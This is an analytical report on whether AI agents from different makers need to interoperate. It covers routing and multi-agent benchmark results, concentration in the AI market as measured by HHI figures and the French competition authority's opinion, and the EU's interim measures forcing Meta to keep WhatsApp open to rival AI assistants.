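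4. It receives the result as text, data or a file.
5. It pays any extra fare. The core rules of MCP and A2A don't move money, so this step needs a separate payment system.

Google and Anthropic have each handed over the protocol they wrote. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to the same body's new Agentic AI Foundation that December. A foundation can stop one company from rewriting a protocol alone, but it can't make any company accept connections. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a survey updated to May 2026, lists later milestones, including a revised MCP specification from November 2025, version 1.0 of A2A, payment protocols from Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, and an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency.

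These milestones don't show how much agents from different makers interact. Uber's figures on orders from AI agents suggest that consumer use is still tiny. Use inside companies may be much greater, but it is harder to see from outside.

Earlier standards for software agents failed to spread across the open web. Around 2000, a body called FIPA defined a formal language for agents, and the Semantic Web project tried to label web data so that machines could interpret it. Petrova and colleagues attribute the Semantic Web's failure to the effort of labelling data and the difficulty of agreeing on definitions. They also think the agents of the time were too limited to make the work worthwhile. Language models removed that limitation, but they also made the standards less necessary, because agents can now act as adapters between incompatible systems.

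### Reasons to deal with outsiders, and ways to avoid it

However capable an AI agent becomes, it can't book a flight alone, because only the airline can allocate a seat and only the bank can move the money. The airline may also want its own agent to negotiate the fare. The traveller wants a lower fare than the airline does, so a single agent working for both would have a conflict of interest.

Private data is another reason for AI systems to work with other makers' systems. A hospital's agent could tell a pharmacy's agent that a drug is unsafe for a patient without handing over her records. Even a more capable pharmacy agent would need to ask, because it can't deduce an allergy it has no evidence of.

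Buyers also want substitutes. A company that can send its work to any of three suppliers can bargain over the price and keep operating if one fails. This need is commercial rather than technical, because the company might want all three suppliers even if any one could do all the work.

But none of this requires AI systems from different makers. The airline may have only an ordinary booking system, or a website that an agent can use as a person would, if the airline tolerates it. If the airline does have an agent, both sides may rent copies of the same model and give them different instructions. Dai's idea of coordination as a service would give them a reason to choose the same provider.

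A firm can also bring work in-house. Suppose an outside specialist reviews a contract for $10, and the buyer spends another $4 describing the job and checking the result. A general agent that does the work in-house for $13 is cheaper. If a good protocol cuts the $4 to $2, the specialist becomes cheaper, at a total of $12. Protocols can therefore create some of the demand they serve, so heavy use of them wouldn't prove that the systems need each other.

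### Routing each task to the best model

The remaining argument that advanced AI systems need to work with other makers' systems is that those systems may do some tasks better. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that no single model can be best at everything, partly because improving a model in one field can make it worse in another. The paper proposes "expert orchestration", in which a router chooses between models using scores from judges, which are models that rate other models' answers for qualities such as accuracy or legality. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that builds routers.

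One form of routing tries a cheap model first and uses an expensive one only if a judge rejects the cheap model's answer. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per question, the expensive one costs 10 cents, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of the cheap model's answers. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents, plus the cost of the judge. *Beyond Monoliths* cites an experiment, FrugalGPT, in which this method cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. In another, RouterBench, a similar router beat single models at several cost levels, but its quality depended heavily on the judge, because a judge that can't recognise wrong answers accepts them, which lowers quality as well as cost.

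The paper also uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote among independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more often than not. On yes-or-no questions, three models that are each right 70 per cent of the time would give a correct majority 78.4 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If they all fail on the same questions, voting doesn't improve on 70 per cent. Models trained on much the same text probably share many of their errors, so the majority's accuracy should fall between these two figures.

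*SciOrch* (2026) gives some idea of how much models differ. On a test of scientific reasoning, the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 42 per cent of the questions right, while at least one of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o was right on 74 per cent. A router could reach 74 per cent only if it always picked a model that was right. Some of the gap could come from the extra attempts, since a single model with an even chance on a question has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in three independent tries. Two of the three models also came from Google, so the gap is weak evidence that models from different makers are needed.

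Companies already sell this kind of routing. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, which customers use as if it were one model. The standard version picks one model for each request from a pool of several makers' models, while a slower version can combine several. Sakana reports that Fugu beats all publicly accessible models on tests of programming and science. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues likewise report that a small model trained to direct other providers' models outperformed each of them. Both sets of results come from the systems' own developers, and Sakana's main comparison covers scores but not cost. Fugu also couldn't use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos Preview because they weren't publicly accessible, and a router is weakest when the best model isn't for sale.

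### One agent or several

A team of agents often does better than one agent because it uses more tokens. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a research system from Anthropic in which a team was 90.2 per cent more accurate than a single agent but used about 15 times as many tokens. An experiment has to give the team and the single agent the same token budget to find out whether teamwork itself helps.

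Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested four models on questions that need a chain of several facts, comparing a single agent with five kinds of team made from the same model. With 100 tokens for reasoning, too few to be useful, single agents averaged 29.0 per cent and teams that worked in sequence averaged 36.4 per cent. With 500 tokens, single agents were slightly ahead, at 39.0 per cent to 37.6 per cent. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best or statistically level with the best.

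They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C gives about Y, then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A team can still outperform the single agent if that agent uses C poorly, for example by losing track of a fact in a very long document.

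Tran and Kiela's theorem assumes that the single agent can see everything, which isn't true when someone else owns part of the data. If the message M comes from the hospital's private records, the pharmacy's agent chooses between C alone and C together with M. I(Y; C, M) is at least as large as I(Y; C), so an honest message can only add information. The theorem is therefore good evidence against splitting one company's reasoning among several agents, but not against consulting another company that knows something different.

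In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on tasks that require actions. They used the same small model for both arrangements and improved the instructions for each with the same number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team made 1.8 times as many calls during the test. The search for better instructions left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, so almost all the improvement came from the executor. A larger model might benefit more from the extra roles.

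The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, but it varied enormously:

| Task | Single agent | Team | Team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | One agent coordinates the others |
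| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Agents debate as equals |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 51.1% | Coordinator plus direct exchanges |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | Agents work separately |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, so the team of agents wasted its budget passing around work that one agent could have finished.

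Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. However, their teams with a coordinator had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens, which may explain part of their gain in finance.

### Mixing makers

Most of those teams contained copies of one model, so even the gains don't show a need for other makers' models. Jiang and colleagues come closer to testing this. They had one model plan a task and another carry it out, and tried all 16 pairings of four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1) on five sets of tasks. They compared each mixed pair with dividing the tasks between the two models' own teams at the same total cost. For example, suppose one model's team scores 40 per cent at 10 cents a task and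 the other's scores 60 per cent at 30 cents. Dividing the tasks equally between them would score 50 per cent at an average of 20 cents, so a mixed team that costs 20 cents a task has to score more than 50 per cent to do better.

On software repairs, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax beat this baseline by 44 percentage points. MiniMax planning for GPT-5.4 scored 8.1 points below it, and Claude planning for GLM scored 36 points below. The best mixed pairs gained 27.8 points on online tool use, 16.7 on mathematics and 12.4 on medical records. In finance the differences were close to zero because the four models were about equally good. The gains are for the best of many pairings, so luck probably inflates them somewhat.

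The baseline is also fairly easy to beat. In the example above, a mixed team that scored 55 per cent would count as a success, although the stronger model's own team scores 60 per cent for 10 cents more. A further test on online tools is more informative, because it gives the accuracy and cost of every team:

| Planner | Checker | Executor | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
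| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

The mixed team beat the best one-model team by 11.4 points and cost a cent more per task. This is the best evidence here that different makers' models can complement each other, but the comparison didn't include a single agent or a team of different models from the same maker.

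Much of the benefit of mixing models from different makers is lower cost. The model that carries out a task reads about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, so using a cheaper model for that role saves money. With Claude as planner and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as executor, a team solved 80.6 per cent of competition mathematics problems in a test set at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude for both roles. Buyers can run Qwen on their own machines, so they don't need its maker to keep serving it.

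Other tests of mixed teams point in different directions:

- Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only from the stronger model, while those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. Some of the mixtures combined models from one maker.
- *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) trained a coordinator for three small models with different origins. The team scored 82.7 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2 for the best member. After only one round of training it had scored 61.1, so a badly coordinated team was much worse than one good model.
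- *AgentRoom* (2026) paired coding agents. An AI judge preferred Anthropic's Sonnet with OpenAI's Codex to two copies of Sonnet, by 0.721 to 0.669, but the mixed pair passed only 16.0 tests on average against 32.8. There were only three scored runs of the mixed pair, and the paper calls the result exploratory.

*AgentRoom* also found that two copies of Anthropic's Haiku outscored one copy of its more expensive Sonnet, 0.662 to 0.544, at about two-thirds of the cost. In finance, the cheapest of Jiang and colleagues' teams to get the top score used two sizes of Qwen. A provider with several models can therefore offer some of the benefits of specialisation on its own.

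### Patchwork AGI

If specialisation remains advantageous, general capability might appear first in a network of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this possibility patchwork AGI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. In a patchwork AGI, no single agent could do all these tasks, but the agents could do them together by passing tasks to one another.

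"Distributional AGI Safety" gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. One agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinator assembles the report. The paper predicts that such networks will grow because a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers will buy cheaper specialists where these are good enough. The MCP and A2A protocols would let agents find those specialists and combine their skills. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow very quickly, and a better coordinator could suddenly make it far more capable.

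This might be hard to notice, since there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

The hypothesis favours a market with many makers less than it first appears to. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents could be copies of one model, as in Dai's argument about companies. Even if the specialists came from a hundred companies, they would depend on whoever ran the coordinator, as they would on whoever ran a router.

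Some of the paper's evidence is also becoming dated. In December 2025 it cited the limits of individual models, including that most couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put the length of task that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. A network has fewer gaps to fill if its best model can do more, though this result doesn't show that one model can do everything.

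### Whether the need will shrink

As a single system improves at a task, a team can add less value. Suppose success is worth $10 and coordinating a team costs $1. If a single system succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a team that always succeeded would add $4 of value, so it could be worth using. If the single system succeeds 95 per cent of the time, that team would add only 50 cents, which is less than it costs to coordinate.

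Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. On two later benchmarks, this rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each test used only 20 tasks. The exact threshold is doubtful, because the statistical effect behind it became only suggestive after they corrected for testing many factors at once. Working in teams also helped OpenAI's models on financial analysis, where they averaged 46.5 per cent alone, just above the threshold, and reached 79 per cent in teams with a coordinator.

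People will probably also give better systems harder tasks. An agent that can reliably check a contract may be asked to negotiate a merger, and fail at that half the time. The need for outside help could then shift to the harder tasks instead of disappearing. Jiang and colleagues found large gains with stronger models than Kim and colleagues had used, which is some evidence that this need won't decline quickly.

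The technical need for specialists therefore seems likely to shrink for any fixed task, but it may or may not shrink across all tasks. The commercial need could last longer, because a cheap model remains attractive for easy work however good the best model becomes. The need to reach counterparties and private data shouldn't shrink as long as different people own them. But an agent could meet that need through a website, a simple tool or another copy of itself, so the need guarantees contact between organisations but not a market with several AI makers.

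### Measuring the advantage of mixed teams

The most useful measurement would be the advantage of mixed-maker teams at equal cost:

advantage = success rate of the best mixed-maker team − success rate of the best single-maker system

The single-maker side of the test should include a lone agent and teams built from all of one company's models. Otherwise, a gain from using several agents, or from pairing a large model with a small one, could be mistaken for a gain from combining different makers' models. Researchers should choose the teams on practice tasks and score them on new ones, to avoid rewarding lucky combinations. Every agent should have access to the same data, because the value of private data is a separate question.

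They would then have to repeat the test with each generation of models. If the advantage on today's tasks fell from 12 points to 7 and then to 2, single systems would be catching up on those tasks. Testing new tasks that the best single system fails about half the time would show whether the need had shifted to other work. An advantage that stayed near 10 points on those new tasks through several generations would be strong evidence of a lasting technical need.

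Cost comparisons also need care, because prices reflect competition. A leading company could cut its prices until mixed teams no longer looked worthwhile, then raise them after its rivals had left. Reporting the computing power used as well as the price would help show whether a single system was more efficient or only temporarily cheap.

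## What the AI market shows about concentration and switching

Easy replacement of AI providers does not seem to be enough to spread the market across many firms. Many customers already use more than one provider, and a business can often buy competing models from the same cloud company. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold most of the market, both in a count of AI assistants and in one of business customers.

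### The French inquiry into AI agents

The fullest official account is the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority. The authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative in January 2026, received about forty responses to a public consultation, and heard from companies including Google and OpenAI. The opinion uses "agent" broadly, covering both chatbots that only answer questions and systems that carry out tasks, and excludes the relationship between agents and search engines. It describes a sector and doesn't judge whether any company has broken competition law. A legal case would need a narrower definition, based on which products customers would switch to if one supplier raised its price.

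OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 per cent of the worldwide sector in May 2026, according to the best-known figure in the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion. The figure comes from the research firm Sensor Tower, which the authority cites through an article on the French news site 01net. The authority doesn't say in the opinion what the percentage measures. *AI agents*, its short English version, refers to "the vast majority of users", so the figure probably measures use rather than revenue.

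The HHI depends on how the three firms split their joint share of 84 per cent. Equal shares of 28 per cent would contribute 3 × 28² = 2,352 points, while shares of 49, 30 and 5 per cent would contribute 3,326. The second split may be closer to the truth, because 01net reported that ChatGPT had lost its majority for the first time. Either way, the sector is above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market.

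Counts of users can also mislead. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in March 2026, and Google claimed more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in every monthly count but only about one in four weekly counts, so ChatGPT probably has a large lead despite the similar totals. Both figures also count a person who asks one question the same as a person who works with the agent all day.

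To see how agents recommend products, the Autorité de la concurrence asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 shopping questions about electronics, household appliances, accommodation and transport, plus 200 follow-ups. For electronics and appliances, the follow-up asked for specific offers with prices. The authority sent the questions through the two companies' APIs and recorded the answers and the sources they cited. It warns that the results have no statistical significance and offers them only as clues to how the agents choose sources. It tested only recommendations because no agent on the French market could yet complete a purchase alone.

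The test is only indirect evidence about concentration. An agent that relies on a handful of sources strongly influences which shops its users find. But the test can't show whether those users would change agents if they disliked the recommendations.

### What businesses buy

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures has estimated how the market for business customers divided at the end of 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites its figures, which give Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These shares are enough to calculate most of the HHI:

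40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12 per cent adds at most 144 points (12²), if a single firm has all of it, so the HHI is between 2,770 and 2,914.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that put Anthropic first. Any bias would affect the ranking much more than the level of concentration. If ten of Anthropic's percentage points belonged to OpenAI, OpenAI would lead, but the three firms would still contribute 2,710 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If those ten percentage points belonged to many tiny firms, the three would contribute 2,070, and the market would still be highly concentrated.

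Menlo's figures leave out consumers, and in France at least, ChatGPT had more visitors than any other agent in September 2025. If the shares measure spending, as Brookings' description implies, they may also miss much of the use of open-weight models, because companies can run free models on their own machines without paying the models' makers.

OpenAI used to lead this market. According to Brookings, Anthropic and Google grew dramatically over two years and Anthropic took first place, but the market remained just as concentrated. So first place in AI has not been very secure so far, though being among the leaders has been valuable.

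The change of leader does not prove that customers switched, because in a fast-growing market a rival can take the lead by winning new spending. Suppose the leader sells $5 billion a year in a $10 billion market. If the market doubles and all the new spending goes to other firms, the leader's share falls from 50 to 25 per cent without it losing any customers.

Programming tools provide somewhat better evidence of switching. Programmers were already using Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which relied largely on Anthropic's models, when Anthropic launched its own tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings cites an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that the three now have roughly equal shares and together hold more than 70 per cent of the market, which implies an HHI of at least about 1,630. Claude Code caught up with two established products in about a year, so programmers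 can't have been very tightly locked in to them. But Anthropic was already a leading supplier of models, and Cursor was one of its customers. Competition between the tools increased, but they did not become less dependent on a few model makers.

### What falling prices show

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so it also falls when a better model goes on sale at an old model's price. Over the same period, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of language models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The developer with the best model at a given price usually kept that position for only a few months.

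Some of this is surely fierce competition, but prices also fall when costs do. In the entry model from the section on scale, four equal firms charge a third more than their running cost. If better chips and software cut the cost of a task from 30 cents to 6, the price falls by 80 per cent, from 40 cents to 8, while the number of firms and their 25 per cent margin stay the same. To tell whether competition had become stronger, one would have to compare prices with running costs, and AI companies publish little about those costs.

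The index uses developers' per-token API prices. It leaves out consumer subscriptions and discounts that large customers negotiate. It also doesn't measure how many people use each model, so a developer can offer the best value on the OECD's measure and have hardly any customers. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

AI bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because some tasks may come to use many more tokens. The Autorité de la concurrence cites research suggesting that agents may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. If a task starts to need 20 times as many tokens while the price per token falls by 80 per cent, the task costs four times as much. Higher bills could increase switching, because they give companies more reason to look for a cheaper supplier.

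### How easily customers can leave

The Autorité de la concurrence finds that launching an AI agent is much easier than training the model behind it, because a newcomer can rent a model or download an open-weight one. In June 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 through their clouds. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available from Amazon and Microsoft, but Gemini 3 was available only from Google. An Amazon cloud customer could therefore switch from Claude to GPT-5 without changing cloud provider, but not to Gemini. Amazon says the French utility Veolia uses almost all the models in Amazon's catalogue.

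Such a catalogue makes it easy for customers to switch models but harder to leave the cloud provider. The cloud market is itself concentrated. According to the OECD, the three largest providers had 74 per cent of it in 2023, which implies an HHI of at least 1,825.

The French authority thinks it is harder for an agent to grow than to enter the market, and the first barrier it names is access to users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, Microsoft can build Copilot into Word, and Meta can offer Meta AI to WhatsApp's three billion users. One company told the authority that the main obstacle for agents is often distribution rather than the model's ability. Agents with many users also collect more data about what people ask and whether the answers satisfy them.

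The authority also lists running costs, which can far exceed the cost of training once an agent is popular. This is a less convincing reason for concentration, because running costs grow with the number of users and so don't favour large firms in the way that the fixed cost of training does. They still favour a firm that gets cheaper computing or can afford to serve millions of free users for years.

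Customers often use several agents in parallel, which should limit lock-in. The Autorité de la concurrence attributes this to free versions and to the mix of general and specialised agents. However, it relies on what companies told it and gives no figure for how many customers do this or how they divide their work. AI providers that want to avoid regulation have good reason to tell an authority that their customers can leave freely. Even an accurate count of customers using several agents could overstate how easily they can switch, since a company can use two providers and still depend on one.

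Using a second agent is also easier than replacing the first, which may hold years of conversations and saved instructions. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for moving this kind of information to Claude. The user pastes a request written by Anthropic into her old agent, which writes out what it has stored about her, and she pastes the answer into Claude. Google offered a very similar tool for Gemini in France about two months later. The traveller could use such a tool to tell her new agent in a minute that she prefers aisle seats and hates early flights.

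These tools work only as long as the old provider tolerates them, because it could instruct its agent to refuse the request. They also copy the information only once, so if the traveller keeps using both agents, each will soon have information that the other lacks.

Businesses face larger switching costs. They have to connect the new agent to their software, retrain staff and lose some productivity during the change. They may also have to repeat security approvals, or have years left on a contract. The Model Context Protocol helps with the connections, but companies told the authority that its specification changes often and that passing permissions between systems remains difficult. An outside agent may also get less access to a firm's documents and calendars than the agent that comes with the firm's office software.

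Brookings is more optimistic about companies that build applications on other makers' models. If one supplier cut them off, they could switch to another with a model about as good at programming. They could also use cheap Chinese open-weight models. Martin Casado of the investment firm a16z says there is an "80% chance" that a startup seeking his firm's support uses one, whereas programmers inside large companies seldom do. His figure is one investor's estimate, but it suggests that data on large businesses may be a poor guide to startups.

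### What the French authority recommends

The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that companies make portability work, so that users can change agents without losing much information or functionality. It also recommends that large integrated firms let outside agents work with their services and publish complete, current documentation so that developers can maintain the connections. These recommendations are not binding. The authority prefers enforcing existing law to writing new rules, and it wants any new rules to come from the European Union.

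For shopping agents, it calls for open standards that no dominant firm controls. Two of the three market leaders helped write the main candidates. OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe. Shops apply to join OpenAI's programme and then regularly send it their catalogues. Google and partners including Shopify, Walmart and Carrefour developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, which lets a shop publish a file describing what its site can do. Anyone can read and reuse the code of both protocols, but this doesn't guarantee shops access, because OpenAI can reject those that apply to its programme.

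### How far interoperability explains the pattern

The authority sees no direct network effects among AI agents, since nobody gains immediately when someone else uses ChatGPT. If customers gain nothing from reaching one another, interoperability can't limit concentration by letting them do so across providers. The International Center for Law & Economics also questioned, in its comments to the inquiry, the assumption that AI markets will develop as earlier digital platforms did.

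Indirect network effects do exist. A popular agent attracts advertisers and add-on developers, and the add-ons make it more useful. Common standards for add-ons could weaken this advantage, because developers could then support a small agent at little extra cost.

Easy replacement could increase concentration. Without a network effect, the leader's share in the tipping model is ½ + q/2t, where q is its quality advantage and t is the strength of customers' tastes. With q = 0.1 and t = 1, the leader gets 55 per cent, the same as under full compatibility. Similar interfaces make the two products closer substitutes, which lowers t. At t = 0.2, the same quality advantage gives the leader 75 per cent. But if the rival's next model is better by the same amount, the rival gets the 75 per cent.

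This would produce a concentrated market whose leader keeps changing, which roughly matches Menlo's figures, although Anthropic had 40 per cent rather than 75. Customers probably still want different things, or divide their spending between providers.

Several other explanations fit some of the facts:

- High fixed costs would explain why there are so few leaders. Brookings reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, himself attributes the market's structure to the cost of developing models. Even Apple chose to rely on Google's models.
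- Better models would explain why these particular firms lead. In July 2026 they topped the ranking of models that the French authority consulted, with open-weight models somewhat behind. But the gaps had narrowed since 2023, so quality alone would have to produce large differences in share from fairly small differences in performance.
- Control of distribution helps to explain Google's position, but not Anthropic's, which has no phone system or office suite of its own. Meta and Microsoft have enormous distribution and are outside the top three, though Sensor Tower's count may miss some use of assistants inside other apps.
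- Lock-in might protect the leaders as a group. It didn't keep OpenAI in first place among businesses, although most of the growth may have come from new customers who weren't yet locked in to anyone.

Fixed costs are probably the most important of these, since they fit both the small number of leaders and the changes in their order.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Market shares at a single date can't show which explanation is right. It would be more useful to observe shares and switching before and after a change in portability or platform access, because the explanations predict different results:

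| Main cause of concentration | If portability improves | If a popular app admits rival agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | More switching, and smaller firms gain | Little change |
| Control of distribution | Little change | Rivals gain users |
| Better models | Customers move faster to the best model | Only good rivals gain |
| Fixed costs | More switching, but among the same few firms | Some rivals gain, but few can afford to stay |

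A comparison group is essential, because switching might have increased anyway:

effect = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose 2 per cent of customers switch each month in each of two countries. The rate rises to 5 per cent in the country that introduces portability and to 3 per cent in the other. The effect of portability is the difference between the two increases, 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. If the leading firms' joint share stays at 84 per cent, portability has made them compete harder for each other's customers but has not increased other firms' share.

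Tools for moving an agent's memory allow a rough test of whether portability affects switching. For about two months in early 2026, French users had such a tool for moving to Claude but not to Gemini. A researcher could compare how many ChatGPT users moved to each before, during and after that period. Advertising and new models would also affect those numbers, so a provider could run a better test by offering the tool to a random half of its users. To test the effect of platform access, a researcher could compare countries where the European Commission's June 2026 order on keeping WhatsApp open to rival assistants applies with countries where it doesn't.

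Measuring switching requires records that follow the same customers across AI providers. A platform that sells models from many companies has such records, but its customers probably chose it because they like to switch, so its data would overstate switching in the whole market. Payment records would cover more people but miss everyone on a free plan. Researchers would also need several years of data, because some business contracts last that long and investors can keep an unprofitable AI company going for just as long. A rival that gained users in the first year might still disappear in the fourth.

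## Whether leading firms let rivals connect

Meta let rival AI assistants operate inside WhatsApp for free, then banned them after putting its own assistant in the app. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered it to let them back in on the old terms. Google, Amazon and OpenAI have also restricted competitors' access to something they control. The harm depends largely on what else those competitors can use. A startup that reaches its users only through WhatsApp could lose most of them in a day, while a programming tool that loses one model supplier can usually switch to another.

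### The WhatsApp case

Meta launched WhatsApp's business interface in 2018 to let companies connect their own software to the app and exchange messages with customers, for example to provide support. AI companies then used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* notes that Meta had encouraged this and had given some AI providers technical help. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* that OpenAI reported 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

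On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude any company whose main service on WhatsApp was AI. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, because the AI only supported its main business. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw. After 15 January, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, except in places such as Italy and Brazil, where national authorities had secured exemptions.

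The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. GDN Online reports that the complainants included the developer of the assistant Poke and the French startup Agentik. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures, orders that apply while an investigation continues. On 4 March Meta lifted the ban but introduced a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

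A fee can exclude a rival as effectively as a ban. Suppose a startup earns $1 a month from each user and spends 40 cents on computing. If WhatsApp charges 1 cent per reply, a user who gets 100 replies a month costs the startup another $1, so it loses 40 cents on her. Meta AI doesn't have this problem, because any fee it paid would stay within Meta.

Hancock reports in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* that Meta made a further offer in May of one month's free access. Meta had also paused its new policy before the Commission acted, according to *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots* (Crofts, 2026). But the pause was voluntary, so Meta could have ended it at any time, and few investors would fund a startup that depended on it.

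On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta must keep those terms until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

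On 20 October the Commission published the full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that AI companies didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

### The legal tests

The Commission can impose interim measures only if it finds an infringement at first sight (prima facie) and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. It alleged that Meta had abused a dominant position, so it also had to find that Meta was dominant.

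The European Commission found that Meta has been dominant in apps that consumers use to message each other across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein since at least January 2023. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that the Commission based this finding on WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects. The Commission wanted to protect a different market, the one for AI assistants, where Meta is outside the top three by Sensor Tower's count. It was therefore concerned that Meta would use its power over messaging to get ahead in AI.

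The alleged abuse was a refusal to give rivals access. If a dominant firm has never granted access, the Commission generally has to prove that competitors can't do without it. The law firm Steptoe points out that the test is easier to meet when a firm withdraws access it had voluntarily offered. Even so, Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistants or merely attractive.

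The third test, urgent and irreparable harm, is the most open to dispute. Ribera warned that the market could tip before an ordinary investigation ended. These investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study Kirkwood cites. The Commission opened its case against Google's shopping service in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024.

Tipping in the strict sense is less likely for AI assistants than for messaging apps because, as the French authority found, nobody gains directly when someone else uses the same assistant. Even without tipping, a startup that loses its users may run out of money within a year, and a decision in the fourth year would come too late to save it.

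Courts don't always accept such reasoning. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, and the court suspended them within months. It found that the Commission's case was open to serious doubt and that the harm was not irreparable. Under the current law, in force since 2004, the Commission has imposed interim measures only twice, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 and now against Meta.

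Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. If the court annulled the order, Meta could charge for access again while the investigation continued. If the appeal took as long as the one over Google's shopping service, the order would expire before the court ruled.

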